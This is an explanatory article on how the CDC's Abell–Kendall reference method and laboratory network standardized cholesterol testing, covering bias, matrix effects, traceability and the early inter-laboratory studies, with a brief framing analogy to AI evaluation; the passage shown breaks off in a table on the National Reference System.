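# How the CDC reference method and laboratory network standardized cholesterol testing, and what this suggests for AI evaluation

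## Why cholesterol results from different laboratories had to agree

Cholesterol standardization aims to make a blood cholesterol result mean the same thing whichever laboratory produced it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, has led this effort in the United States since the 1960s. From 1989 it worked largely through the Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network, a small group of laboratories that all ran one slow chemical method, known as Abell–Kendall, and checked commercial tests against it. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models have a similar problem, because a model's score depends partly on how they run and grade the test. The network is one possible example to follow.

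Cholesterol is a fat-like substance that the body needs for cell membranes and for making steroid hormones and bile acids. On a standard American diet, the body's cells produce about two thirds of it and food supplies the rest, according to *Cholesterol Measurement* (1994), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress. Cholesterol travels through the blood inside particles called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries 60 to 70% of it and is the main source of the plaque that builds up on artery walls. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries 20 to 30%, and very-low-density lipoprotein carries most of the rest. A serum total cholesterol test measures the cholesterol in all these particles together, using serum, the clear liquid left after blood clots. US laboratories report the result in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). Many other countries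 use millimoles per liter (mmol/L); dividing a result in mg/dL by 38.7 gives mmol/L.

Doctors order the test because of coronary heart disease, which killed 478,530 Americans in 1991. Among some 361,000 men screened for a prevention study called the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, those with cholesterol at or above about 263 mg/dL were four times as likely to die of heart disease as those below 182. This correlation did not establish that lowering cholesterol helps, but the Lipid Research Clinics trial provided evidence in 1984 that it does. Researchers gave 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol either the drug cholestyramine or a placebo. After 7.4 years, 7% of the drug group had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, compared with 8.6% of the placebo group. The difference was small in absolute terms, but it persuaded experts at a National Institutes of Health conference,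 and in 1985 the National Cholesterol Education Program (NCEP) began urging Americans to know their cholesterol number.

### One pair of cut-offs for every laboratory

*Report of the National Cholesterol Education Program Expert Panel* (1988) gave doctors a rule for acting on a cholesterol result. Total cholesterol below 200 mg/dL (5.17 mmol/L) was "desirable", 200 to 239 was "borderline-high", and 240 (6.21 mmol/L) or more was "high". Doctors were to use this class, together with other risk factors, to decide whether a patient needed only general advice or further tests, a diet and perhaps drugs. For patients who had further tests, the LDL level then guided treatment. A later version of the guidelines, which VCU's *National Cholesterol Education Program* summarizes, kept both cut-offs for total cholesterol and still treated LDL as the main target of therapy.

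The physician W.H. Voss, in *Detection, evaluation, and treatment of hypercholesterolemia in adults* (1988), called the two cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary, but nonetheless necessary", because the risk curve is continuous. Death rates among the screened men support this, rising across the whole cholesterol range and fastest at the top. Among nonsmokers with normal blood pressure, heart disease killed 1.6 per 1,000 over six years in the fifth of men with the lowest cholesterol, 2.5, 2.7 and 3.8 in the next three fifths, and 6.4 in the fifth at 245 mg/dL and above.

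A cut-off like 240 works differently from the "normal range" that comes with many laboratory tests. *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* (2026), a paper on other blood tests, distinguishes reference intervals, which describe a population, from clinical decision limits, which come from studies of patients' outcomes. If a laboratory reads everything 10% high but has worked out its reference interval on the same instrument, the error shifts the interval and the patient's result together and does little harm. But the error can misclassify patients against the cut-offs of 200 and 240, which don't shift with it because they came from measurements in other laboratories.

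Those other laboratories shared a scale. According to CDC's *Certification Protocol for Clinical Laboratories* (2004), the cut-offs derive from national population studies whose cholesterol tests were standardized to the Abell–Kendall method at the CDC. *Global Standardization of Lipid/Lipoprotein Testing* (Miida, 2024) names two studies that used the method: the Framingham Study, which has followed the residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, and the Lipid Research Clinics trial. The CDC also uses serum from a vein as its standard sample because the population studies did. Some surveys abroad used the same scale. *Longitudinal Trends in Severe Dyslipidemia in the Czech Population* (2023) reports that the CDC monitored the Czech laboratory's total cholesterol results and found them within 2%. A guideline cut-off of 240 therefore means 240 as the CDC would have measured it, so a laboratory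 using another scale unknowingly applies a different cut-off.

The cut-offs made this worse because they fall where cholesterol values are most concentrated. In US survey data from 1988–94, reproduced in PCNA's *Lipid Reference Values* (2020), the median was 200 mg/dL for men and 201 for women. A quarter of men had values between 173 and 200. If they were spread evenly over that interval, a test reading 3% high would move about one man in twenty from below 200 to above it, and a test reading 10% high would move about one in six. GAO put the number of American adults who were candidates for a cholesterol-lowering diet at 52 million, of whom 12.7 million might need drugs, often for life.

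### Bias, scatter and the patient's own variation

A cholesterol test can be wrong because of bias, scatter or both. Bias is the average difference between a test's results and the reference value. In an example from GAO, a laboratory measures a sample ten times and gets 220 mg/dL every time, but the true value is 200. The test has a bias of (220 − 200) / 200, or +10%, and no scatter. Chemists express scatter as the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of repeated results as a percentage of their mean. Five readings of 190, 195, 200, 205 and 210 on the same sample would have no bias and a CV of about 4%.

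The two faults affect patients differently. In 1990 Kaufman and colleagues tested five desk-top analyzers, the small machines used in doctors' offices and at health fairs, under tightly controlled conditions. The figures below are for total cholesterol, as reported by GAO.

| Analyzer | Bias at 200 mg/dL | Scatter (CV) | Specimens in the right risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak Ektachem DT-60 | +1.6% | 2.5% | 95% |
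| Abbott Vision | +1.3% | 2.0% | 94% |
| Reflotron | +6.3% | 13.3% | 83% |
| Seralyzer | +9.8% | 10.2% | 75% |
| DuPont Analyst | +9.7% | 2.6% | 74% |

The Analyst's results were about as repeatable as the Kodak machine's, yet it misclassified a quarter of specimens. It did no better than the Seralyzer, which had the same bias and four times the scatter. Five machines are a small sample, but the College of American Pathologists also calculated that bias alone could cause many misclassifications. Based on the distribution of cholesterol in the US population in 1979, a test with no scatter and a bias of 9% would misclassify about 34% of people.

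A person's cholesterol also varies, so even a perfect laboratory would get different results from the same person on different days. Smith and colleagues pooled 30 studies from 1970 to 1992 and, as GAO reports, found that this within-person biological variation had an average CV of 6.1% for total cholesterol. At that CV, 95% of single results from someone whose usual level is 200 mg/dL would fall between 176 and 224. Some people varied much more. In a study of 40 men, one man's level dropped from nearly 300 to just over 220 mg/dL in a week, while several others' barely changed. *Long-term intra- and inter-individual biological variation of serum lipid* (2022) gives a higher average CV, 10.2% over a year, for 63 men without HIV who took no cholesterol-lowering drugs.

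It might seem that with so much natural movement a few percent of laboratory bias hardly matters. The arithmetic says otherwise. GAO combined the 6.1% with the national goals for laboratories, a bias of at most 3% and a CV of at most 3%, to estimate how far one result could stray:

3 + 1.96 × √(3² + 6.1²) ≈ 16%

The 3 at the front is the bias. The square root combines laboratory scatter with the patient's own variation, and 1.96 widens the total to cover 95% of results. A person whose level is really 240 could get any result from 201 to 279. NCEP's remedy was to average measurements from two occasions, with a third test if the results differed by 30 mg/dL or more. Averaging two results divides the square-root term by √2, which reduces the total to about 12% and the range to 210–270. Further visits would shrink that term again but would not reduce the bias, which recurs at every visit to the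 same laboratory and can be found only by comparison with an outside standard.

### How a laboratory's result gets its scale

An ordinary laboratory uses a **routine method**, a combination of an instrument, a reagent (the chemicals that react with the sample) and a calibrator. By 1994 the CDC had listed 166 such systems for total cholesterol, most of them enzyme-based, from 45 manufacturers. Changing one part can change the result. In a 1993 comparison by Ross and colleagues, the Olympus Demand analyzer read 5.3% too high on average with Technicon's reagents but was almost exactly right with Olympus's own.

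The instrument detects a signal, such as the depth of a color, which must be converted into an amount of cholesterol. The laboratory sets the scale for this conversion by running a **calibrator**, a material with an assigned value. If a manufacturer labels a calibrator 210 when it contains 200, the instrument will read every patient about 5% high, and its results will still be highly repeatable.

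Chemists assign the calibrator's value with a **reference method**, a procedure they understand better than the routine methods and use to judge them. For cholesterol, this is the CDC's version of the Abell–Kendall method, which is too laborious for daily hospital work. Its advantage, Morris (2015) explains in *The clinical impact of assay standardization and traceability*, is that reference methods usually begin by extracting the substance to be measured, which prevents interference from the rest of the serum.

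Enzyme tests work in the whole serum, which made it harder for laboratories to check their accuracy. Patient serum does not keep or travel well, so suppliers sent out processed serum, often freeze-dried. Processing changes the matrix, the mixture around the cholesterol. A **matrix effect** is a false difference that appears because an instrument reacts differently to processed material than to fresh patient serum. Naito and colleagues found a matrix effect of −8.9% for the DuPont Dimension analyzer in Veterans Affairs hospitals, although the hospitals' measurements of fresh serum were accurate. An inspector with only the processed sample would have wrongly concluded that the test was inaccurate, and a laboratory that adjusted its instrument to fit the sample would have biased its patients' results.

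**Commutable material** avoids this problem because it behaves like patient samples in every method. To test whether a material is commutable, chemists measure it and a set of fresh patient samples with both the reference method and a routine method. If the routine method gives results 2% above the reference for the patient samples, it should do the same for the material. Frozen pools of human serum often pass, but the CDC has to verify each pool separately. The most reliable approach is to split fresh patient blood between the two methods instead of using a manufactured sample.

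CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Measurements Traceable to the National Reference System for Cholesterol* (1994) defines **traceability** as a documented relation to the accuracy base. A hospital's result of 215 mg/dL is traceable if records document every step connecting the hospital's calibrator to a comparison with the reference method.

### Agreement and correctness

Having laboratories compare results with one another and move toward the average would have been cheaper, but it would have missed any error they all shared. Laboratories with the same equipment tend to share the same error. In Ross and colleagues' comparison, 39 laboratories ran Kodak's Ektachem 400 and 700 analyzers with Kodak reagents, and as a group they read 4.9% below the reference value. A patient at 250 mg/dL would have come out at about 238, and so "borderline-high" instead of "high". Any one of these laboratories could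 have checked itself against the other 38, found itself in the middle of the group and concluded that its results were accurate.

The same reasoning applies to the reference method itself. Abell–Kendall also measures some plant sterols and cholesterol precursors, and Miida reports that its results are about 2% higher than those of mass spectrometry, which is more exact. Every laboratory could therefore match the CDC perfectly and still report slightly more cholesterol than the blood contains. The CDC knew of mass spectrometry when it set up its network, but kept Abell–Kendall so that new results would remain comparable with those from Framingham and the Lipid Research Clinics trial.

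Keeping the Abell–Kendall scale was defensible for sorting patients. Someone who measured 240 on that scale would measure about 235 by mass spectrometry, and a doctor who compared the 235 with a cut-off of 240 would put the patient in the wrong class, even though 235 was the more accurate result. Laboratories most needed to match the scale researchers had used when they observed the heart attacks. But the small offset was tolerable only because chemists had measured it, and they could measure it only because they had a more exact method than the reference.

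The chain starts with the definitive method, isotope dilution mass spectrometry, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Chemists add a known amount of isotopically labeled cholesterol to a sample and measure the ratio of labeled to ordinary molecules. NIST also supplies the purified cholesterol that the CDC uses to calibrate its reference method. The network laboratories run copies of the CDC's method. Manufacturers compare their systems with a network laboratory on fresh patient serum and use the results to assign values to their calibrators. A hospital then sets its instrument with the manufacturer's calibrator, measures a patient's serum, and sends the result to the doctor, who compares it with the cutoffs of 200 and 240 mg/dL.

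## 1949–1975: the Abell–Kendall method and the first CDC standardization work

Around 1950, laboratories had no common standard to make their cholesterol results comparable. Chemists used many methods that turned cholesterol into a colored product and judged the depth of the color. Boerma (1979), in *Studies in Standardization*, traces the oldest to 1872, when Salkowski mixed cholesterol with sulfuric acid in chloroform and got a red color. In 1885 Liebermann added acetic anhydride and got a green-blue color, and in 1890 Burchard turned that reaction into a quantitative test. Later chemists changed the proportions of the acids or replaced acetic anhydride with ferric chloride, an iron salt. Some extracted the cholesterol from the serum first. Others used "direct" methods, adding the reagent straight to the serum, because this took less work.

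The choice of method could change a result greatly. In *Methods for Lipid Analysis*, Jensen (1961) summarizes Best and colleagues' 1954 comparison of five methods. The new Abell method agreed closely with the older Schoenheimer–Sperry method, which isolates cholesterol by precipitating it with digitonin, a plant compound. The other three gave results 15, 35 and 90 mg/dL higher than Abell's. When Best and colleagues ran the highest-reading method, by Zlatkis and colleagues, on an extract of the serum, its results were similar to Schoenheimer–Sperry's. On the same serum without extraction, they were 90 mg/dL higher. Something that the extraction left behind was producing color, and the researchers suspected a lipid attached to protein.

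Heart disease researchers had the same trouble when the Cooperative Lipoprotein Study tried, from 1951 to 1953, to get four laboratories to make reproducible cholesterol measurements. According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Serum Cholesterol Levels of Adults* (1967), this was one of the hardest parts of the study. One laboratory's results continued to differ from the others' until the study ended, and in 1967 nobody fully understood why.

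### How the Abell–Kendall method works

Abell, Levy, Brodie and Kendall published their method in 1952. They treated serum with potassium hydroxide in alcohol, extracted the cholesterol into a solvent, and measured the cholesterol in a portion of the extract with the Liebermann–Burchard color reaction. The method is accurate because each step before the reaction removes a source of error that affects tests that apply the reaction directly to serum.

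About three quarters of the cholesterol in serum is bound to fatty acids in molecules called esters, which produce different amounts of color in the test than free cholesterol does. Boerma dissolved several esters in water with a detergent and compared them with the same amount of free cholesterol. Cholesterol linoleate, the most abundant, gave 30% more color, the palmitate about 7% more and the oleate 6% less. Weighted by the esters' shares in serum, these figures suggest that a direct test, which doesn't split the esters first, would read about 11% high from this cause alone if it were calibrated with free cholesterol and the remaining esters colored like free cholesterol. This estimate is rough, because some of the palmitate precipitated and Boerma could not accurately predict the error in mixed samples. The Abell–Kendall method avoids the problem by using potassium hydroxide to split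 off the fatty acids, so that all the cholesterol is in the same form as the pure cholesterol in the standard.

**Extraction.** The chemist then shakes the mixture with a solvent that does not mix with water. Abell and colleagues used petroleum ether; the CDC's version uses hexane. Cholesterol moves into the solvent, while proteins and most pigments, including bilirubin, stay in the watery layer. If bilirubin stayed with the cholesterol, the color reagent would oxidize it to biliverdin, which absorbs light at almost the same wavelength as the cholesterol product. In the direct method that Boerma used, 10 micromoles of bilirubin per liter added about 2 mg/dL to the result. At ten times that level, which occurs in jaundice, the error would be about 19 mg/dL if it grew in proportion.

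**Evaporation.** The chemist evaporates a measured portion of the extract so that the reagent is added to dry cholesterol rather than a watery sample. Water reacts violently with the reagent. Boerma found that a tenth of a milliliter of water raised the temperature of 5 mL of reagent by 45 °C within ten seconds, while the same volume of a standard in acetic acid did not warm it. Heat speeds up both the color reaction and the fading that follows, so in a direct test the patient's serum and the standard may react at quite different temperatures.

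Finally, the chemist adds the Liebermann–Burchard reagent, a mixture of acetic anhydride, acetic acid and concentrated sulfuric acid. It converts cholesterol into a charged molecule that absorbs light most strongly at about 620 nanometers, in the orange-red range. The color deepens and then fades, so the chemist has to keep every tube at the same temperature and read it after the same interval. The Association for Clinical Biochemistry's *Cholesterol (blood, plasma, serum)* (2012) gives the same sequence for the modern CDC method, from potassium hydroxide to the reading at 620 nanometers.

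### From absorbance to mg/dL

An instrument measures how much light the colored solution absorbs. Absorbance is proportional to the amount of colored product, so a chemist can calculate the cholesterol in a patient's sample by comparing its absorbance with that of a sample containing a known amount.

In this example with invented numbers, a chemist extracts the cholesterol from 0.5 mL of serum into 10 mL of solvent and evaporates 4 mL of the extract. The residue contains four tenths of the cholesterol, the amount in 0.2 mL of serum. With the reagent's own absorbance subtracted, the absorbance is 0.400 for a standard tube containing 0.40 mg of pure cholesterol and 0.450 for the patient's tube.

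Cholesterol in the patient's tube = 0.40 mg × (0.450 / 0.400) = 0.45 mg

Concentration in serum = 0.45 mg / 0.2 mL = 2.25 mg/mL = 225 mg/dL

The calculation assumes that the solvent picked up all the cholesterol. If it picked up only 99%, and the standard did not go through the extraction, the patient's result would be about 223.

Boerma reports that by 1979, after some 20 years of experience with the Abell–Kendall method, comparisons with mass spectrometry and enzyme tests had indicated that its results were about 1% too low. A reference center corrected the error by improving the extraction and gave the change little publicity. Boerma called the finding remarkable and doubted that such a small correction was of any benefit at that point.

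Extraction also depends on the shaking device, tube size, timing and temperature. As Boerma put it, "not everyone's Abell method *is* the Abell-method", so two laboratories could follow the 1952 paper and still get different results.

### What else the method counts as cholesterol

Abell and colleagues used **countercurrent distribution** to test whether their method measured only cholesterol. A chemist repeatedly shakes a material with two liquids that do not mix. Different substances divide between the liquids in different proportions, so any contaminant gradually separates from the cholesterol. Jensen reports that only about 2% of the material the method counted as cholesterol was something else.

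The 1952 paper also reported that the Schoenheimer–Sperry method gave the same results. This agreement is weaker evidence because Schoenheimer–Sperry ends with the same color reaction, and the digitonin it uses to isolate cholesterol also precipitates many closely related compounds. The agreement made gross contamination unlikely, but both results could have included the same few percent of other molecules.

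Those molecules are mostly other sterols, members of cholesterol's chemical family. They pass through the hydrolysis and extraction along with cholesterol, and many also produce color. Boerma collected published estimates of how much they add to a Liebermann–Burchard result: 1 to 2% for cholestanol, 1 to 3% for dehydrocholesterol and 0.4 to 1.3% for Δ7 sterols. Some authors reported totals of 10%, which Boerma attributed to unreliable techniques. In later CDC work, Myers, Kimberly and colleagues report in *A Reference Method Laboratory Network for Cholesterol* (2000) that other sterols, namely cholesterol's precursors and plant sterols, may explain more than half of the method's small offset from mass spectrometry.

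### The CDC's first program

In June 1957 the Framingham researchers called a conference on long-term heart studies in Brookline, Massachusetts. Research groups had been exchanging serum specimens, and the wide range of results worried them. The conference recommended that a national laboratory study cholesterol testing and evaluate the methods in use. The job went to the CDC, then called the Communicable Disease Center. Boerma dates an experimental program there to 1957, and the National Center for Health Statistics dates the cooperative program to 1958. Gerald Cooper, a chemist and physician, ran the central laboratory. He had joined the CDC in 1952, according to ADLM's *Gerald R. Cooper, PhD*.

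Morris writes that the program's chemists first had to find out whether freeze-dried human serum would work as a shared test material, prepare very pure cholesterol as a standard, and measure how far laboratories disagreed. The National Heart Institute joined the work in 1961, after concluding that questionable cholesterol measurements had caused many heart disease studies to fail. In 1962 the World Health Organization (WHO) made the CDC a reference center for blood lipids. By 1965 the CDC was serving 65 laboratories in the United States and 18 abroad.

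From late 1959 to 1962, the CDC's laboratory measured cholesterol for the first national Health Examination Survey, which obtained usable results for 6,502 adults. Cooper's group used a ferric chloride method, which they expected to become the method of choice. By the time they finished, they had come to think Abell–Kendall was about as reliable and closer to the true values, as judged by gas chromatography, a technique that separates substances as vapors.

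The survey's statisticians now had thousands of results on what looked like the wrong scale. With "some misgivings" they decided to convert them. The CDC took 134 specimens and measured each three times by each method. The ferric chloride results averaged 232.5 mg/dL and the Abell–Kendall results 214.7, and the statisticians settled on this conversion:

Abell–Kendall value = 0.924 × ferric chloride value

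A ferric chloride result of 260 mg/dL thus became 240. The conversion worked well for groups but was less dependable for single specimens. The converted value differed from the measured Abell–Kendall value by 4.1 mg/dL on average, and individual differences ranged from −16.5 to +25.8. Because the CDC measured the 134 specimens after the survey ended, the statisticians also could not be fully sure that the same factor applied to the survey's own samples.

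In another check, a second laboratory measured 101 of the survey's specimens, and the CDC's results averaged 4.7 mg/dL higher. But the CDC's results were lower for all nine specimens from one survey location, compared with only 19 of the other 92. One of the laboratories had evidently made an error, but without an agreed reference, the National Center for Health Statistics could not tell which.

According to Boerma, the CDC's cooperative program for other laboratories had three parts. A laboratory first analyzed samples whose values it knew and corrected its own faults. It then analyzed samples whose values only the CDC knew. In the third part, the CDC kept sending samples to check long-term performance and could grant a certificate after a period of good results, so the certificate covered past work. Boerma counts more than 800 participating laboratories over 20 years, while *An approach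 to accurate and precise lipid measurements* (1989) gives more than 500 for all the CDC's lipid programs over a longer period. Neither source explains the difference.

The program applied WHO limits, which allowed a laboratory's average to differ from the reference value by up to 5%. Two laboratories could therefore both pass and still disagree seriously. Boerma took the cholesterol results of 6,006 Dutch adults from a heart screening project and calculated how two laboratories would have classified them if one read 4% high and the other 4% low. The first would have called 431 people "elevated" and the second 210.

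### A survey of ordinary laboratories, 1964–1966

The CDC's program mainly served research. To study everyday testing, the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene set up a similar program for hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices, with the CDC as its primary reference laboratory. Laessig, Basteyns and colleagues published the results in November 1967 in *Evaluation of Cholesterol Determinations Among Clinical Laboratories in Wisconsin*.

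From December 1964 to November 1966, the state laboratory mailed out 32 serum samples, two at a time, without telling participants whether a sample was high, low, or a duplicate of another. The "true" value of each sample was the average of the results from four reference laboratories. The CDC and a commercial laboratory used extraction methods that included hydrolysis. The state laboratory and the fourth laboratory used an automated ferric chloride method. The true values were therefore close to the Abell–Kendall scale but did not come from that method alone. Sixty-nine laboratories returned enough data to analyze.

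| Type of method | Laboratories | Average error | Scatter of the group's error from sample to sample (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 56 | +15.8 mg/dL | 7.4 mg/dL |
| Extraction | 13 | +3.6 mg/dL | 10.8 mg/dL |

More than four fifths of the laboratories used direct methods, and their results were consistently high. Laessig and colleagues attributed this to other substances in the serum that reacted like cholesterol, and warned doctors to expect results about 16 mg/dL above the actual level. Comparing these laboratories only with one another would have hidden most of the error.

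The extraction group's average error was small because high and low errors partly canceled out. Its mean error was +24 mg/dL on one sample in January 1965 and −23 on one that November. Individual laboratories also disagreed widely. On the January sample, which had a true value of 219, the 13 laboratories reported results from 207 to 298. Extraction removed a large shared bias, but it did not prevent careless work, and its extra steps gave laboratories more chances to make mistakes.

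Skill mattered within each type of method. Laessig and colleagues judged every laboratory by four criteria of accuracy and consistency, comparing it with others that used the same type of method so that the method's bias would not count against it. About 47% met three or four of the criteria, and 26% met one or none. All six laboratories that met all four used commercial kits, but so did four of the six that met none. The laboratories had joined voluntarily, so they probably cared more about quality than most, and Wisconsin's laboratories as a whole may well have been worse.

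### Serum calibrators for long studies

Few studies had the resources to run Abell–Kendall on every blood sample. Instead, a study could put its results on the Abell–Kendall scale by calibrating a faster method with serum whose cholesterol the CDC had already measured. Unlike pure cholesterol in a solvent, serum contains esters, water and protein, as a patient's sample does. Much of the error these cause therefore affects both the calibrator and the sample, and cancels out. Boerma writes that trials coordinated by the CDC had proved this a practical way to reduce the upward bias of Liebermann–Burchard tests. The calibrator had to be stable for years and the same in every vial, and relying on a single calibrator was risky.

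When a study runs out of a calibrator, it has to switch to a new one. If the new calibrator's labeled value is wrong, everyone's cholesterol appears to change, and researchers might attribute the change to diet or age. Chemists can guard against this by keeping some of each calibrator and measuring old and new side by side, which puts them all on one scale. A wrong label then stands out from the others, provided that the serum has not changed in storage. An error common to all the labels can be found only by comparing the calibrators with something outside the series.

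The CDC also learned from the ten-year Lipid Research Clinics Program, which ran the cholestyramine trial. Myers and colleagues write that to get consistent enough results, reference laboratories needed to share the same quality-control materials, the samples that a laboratory measures in each run to check its own work.

### Enzymes replace acid in routine laboratories

The Liebermann–Burchard reagent is corrosive, gives off acid vapor and is hazardous to prepare. In the early 1970s chemists found a gentler alternative in enzymes, the proteins that carry out chemical reactions in living things. In 1973 Richmond described a cholesterol oxidase from a bacterium, *Nocardia*, and used it to measure cholesterol in serum. The next year *Enzymatic Determination of Total Serum Cholesterol*, by Allain, Poon, Richmond and colleagues, described how to do the whole test with a single water-based reagent.

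Three reactions follow one another in the tube:

1. Cholesterol ester hydrolase splits the esters into free cholesterol and fatty acids, as potassium hydroxide does in Abell–Kendall.
2. Cholesterol oxidase converts the free cholesterol into another compound, cholestenone, and produces hydrogen peroxide.
3. A third enzyme, peroxidase, uses the hydrogen peroxide to join two other chemicals, phenol and 4-aminoantipyrine, into a dye that absorbs light most strongly at 500 nanometers.

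The enzyme test worked on untreated serum, so laboratories could skip the extraction and evaporation. It used a small sample and avoided many of the false reactions of the direct acid tests. Its calibration curve was linear up to 600 mg/dL, well above most patients' levels. These features suited automated instruments, and by 1979 laboratories were using enzymes widely. Chemists kept adapting the test, and Boerma counted about 60 articles on enzyme methods in *Clinical Chemistry* from 1976 to 1978.

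Allain and colleagues reported that their results correlated well with the Abell–Kendall method. Correlation shows that two tests rank samples in much the same way, but their values can still differ. A test that read every sample 10% high would correlate perfectly with the reference. In one comparison that Boerma describes, an enzyme method was about as precise as Abell–Kendall but read a few percent lower.

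Enzyme tests had other weaknesses that mattered more in a reference than in a hospital. The first enzyme has to split every ester in the time allowed, and it works too slowly on some esters that manufacturers added to control serum. The second also oxidizes several other sterols, though not in important amounts. Because the tests don't separate the cholesterol from the serum, bilirubin, hemoglobin and drugs can interfere with the final color. Results also depend on how active the enzymes are, and laboratories bought their enzymes from different suppliers. Boerma found that results from enzyme methods varied between laboratories as much as results from other methods did, and concluded that enzyme methods could serve as a reference only with standardized enzyme preparations and foolproof detection.

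When routine laboratories moved to enzymatic tests, the CDC kept the older Abell–Kendall method to check them, because it needed no enzymes and separated the cholesterol from most of the serum before measuring it. By the mid-1970s the CDC also had years of results on the Abell–Kendall scale. It had usually used freeze-dried serum to transfer that scale to routine laboratories. The serum had worked well enough for calibrating the acid tests, but Morris notes that it gave inaccurate calibrations with the enzymes, so the CDC could no longer rely on it.

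## 1975–1991: choosing the reference method and testing whether it could be copied

By the mid-1970s the CDC had used Abell–Kendall in its own programs for years, but chemists had checked the method largely against other color tests, which could share its errors. In 1975 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry (now ADLM), the professional society of US laboratory chemists, formed a study group to choose a reference method for cholesterol. According to ADLM, Gerald Cooper of the CDC, whose laboratory ran Abell–Kendall, chaired the group.

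The study group and the CDC compared five candidate methods and chose the CDC's version of Abell–Kendall. The group judged the candidates against isotope dilution mass spectrometry, a quite different technique. Chemists at another federal agency, the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988), made those measurements. The different technique and the separate agency lessen the doubt that Cooper's two roles might have cast on the choice.

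Boerma defines a definitive method as one in which exhaustive investigation has found no source of bias. A reference method needs only negligible bias "for stated practical purposes", so it may have a known error if it is small enough for the intended use.

### How isotope dilution works

*Total serum cholesterol by isotope dilution/mass spectrometry* (White, Welch and colleagues, 1980) describes the method that the bureau developed for the study group. The method uses a labeled form of cholesterol, in which seven hydrogen atoms are replaced with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Labeled and ordinary cholesterol behave almost identically in the laboratory, but a mass spectrometer, which sorts charged molecules by mass, can distinguish them.

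1. The chemist adds a known weight of labeled cholesterol to the serum, roughly equal to the weight of cholesterol already there, and lets the two mix fully.
2. The chemist splits the cholesterol esters, separates the cholesterol from the rest of the serum, and attaches a small chemical group that helps it evaporate.
3. A gas chromatograph separates the cholesterol from remaining substances, and the mass spectrometer compares the signal at mass 458, from ordinary cholesterol, with the signal at mass 465, from the labeled form.
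4. The chemist measures two mixtures of known composition in the same way, one with slightly less ordinary cholesterol than the sample and one with slightly more, and reads the sample's value off the line between them.

In an invented example, a chemist adds 1.00 mg of labeled cholesterol to 0.50 mL of serum. Two calibration mixtures, with 1.00 and 1.10 mg of ordinary cholesterol per milligram of labeled cholesterol, give signal ratios of 0.98 and 1.08. The sample's ratio is 1.03, halfway between those two, so it contains 1.05 mg of ordinary cholesterol per milligram of labeled cholesterol.

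Cholesterol in the sample = 1.05 × 1.00 mg = 1.05 mg

Concentration in serum = 1.05 mg / 0.50 mL = 2.10 mg/mL = 210 mg/dL

If the chemist spills or fails to extract a fifth of the cholesterol, the sample then holds 0.84 mg of ordinary cholesterol and 0.80 mg of labeled cholesterol. The ratio is still 1.05, and the result is still 210. In the Abell–Kendall method, the same loss would lower the result by a fifth, unless the standard had lost as much. However, the label is free cholesterol, while most of the cholesterol in serum is in esters, so the result will still be too low if the chemist doesn't split the esters completely.

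White and colleagues measured five serum pools four times each over several weeks. The CV of a single measurement was 0.36%, or about 0.7 mg/dL at a cholesterol level of 200 mg/dL. They also checked for interference by repeating measurements at other masses, which can reveal a contaminant even if the chemists don't know what it is. *Validation of New Instrumentation for Isotope Dilution Mass Spectrometric Determination* (Ellerbe, Phinney and colleagues, 1999) explains that this is a strong check because a contaminant would go undetected only if it left every chromatography column at the same moment as cholesterol and broke into the same charged fragments in the same proportions.

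Even a definitive method can give wrong results if its standard is impure. The Karolinska Institute in Sweden had developed its own isotope dilution method, whose results differed from the bureau's by a few percent on the same serum pools. *Comparison of two isotope dilution/mass spectrometric methods* traces the difference to the Swedish cholesterol standard, which contained lathosterol, a closely related sterol. When the Swedish chemists switched to the bureau's pure cholesterol, the average difference fell to 0.2%. Repeating the Swedish measurements with the same standard would not have revealed the impurity.

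The method was too demanding to spread widely. GAO says it was slow and needed special equipment and costly materials. Ellerbe and colleagues describe an original routine in which an operator had to stay at the machine and choose each injection. The operator measured each sample and standard twice in succession, and a third time if the two ratios differed by more than 0.5%. The chemists then repeated the measurements on another day. They used the same heavily modified spectrometer for 20 years. When they replaced it in 1997, they remeasured old cholesterol samples to show that the two machines agreed to within 0.2%. Abell–Kendall was also laborious, but it needed only ordinary laboratory skills and a much simpler instrument to read the color.

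### Fourteen laboratories try to copy the method

A reference method that worked only at the CDC would have had limited use. Boerma's warning that not everyone's Abell method was the same gave reason to doubt that it would work elsewhere. By 1979, according to Boerma, reference laboratories in Prague and Rotterdam were running the CDC's manual procedure without changes. But these were two specialist centers, and their experience could not show how well laboratories in general would manage.

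Cooper, Smith, Duncan and colleagues published a larger test in 1986. Fourteen laboratories learned the procedure, took a readiness check, and then each analyzed 10 serum pools in eight separate runs. A run is one batch of samples with its own calibration, so repeating the runs showed how much a laboratory's results varied from batch to batch. Using 10 pools made it unlikely that a laboratory would look accurate because of luck with one sample.

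The study found that scatter, measured as CV, could stay below 1.5% within a laboratory and below 3% between laboratories. The average biases were also small, but Myers and colleagues make clear that these are differences from the CDC's values, not from mass spectrometry.

| Average bias, in either direction | Laboratories | Largest resulting error at 240 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 6 | 2.4 mg/dL |
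| 1% to 1.5% | 6 | 3.6 mg/dL |
| 1.5% to 3% | 2 | 7.2 mg/dL |

All 14 were therefore well within the 5% that the WHO limits allowed. However, some of the laboratories with biases just over 1% may have differed from the best six only by chance, because at a CV of 1.5%, the average of eight independent results has a 95% margin of about 1%. Having 10 pools in each run would narrow this margin, but by less if an error in a run affected all 10.

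The laboratories that failed the readiness check had more scatter in the main study. Because they stayed in the study, their results could be used to test whether the check predicted performance. The difference in scatter also suggests that a written procedure was not enough, since every laboratory was trying to follow the same method and some were less able to do so. Organizers could find the weaker laboratories beforehand with a short test and give them more training.

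The study could not detect an error in the CDC's own method. That required the definitive method.

### The National Reference System for Cholesterol

The National Committee for Clinical Laboratory Standards, which brought together professional societies, manufacturers and government agencies, organized these methods into a hierarchy. According to GAO, the resulting National Reference System for Cholesterol grew out of work the committee began in 1977. A laboratory could use any instrument or chemistry if it could trace its results up the hierarchy.

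| Level | What it consisted of | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive method | Isotope dilution mass spectrometry, tied to the basic units of measurement | NIST |
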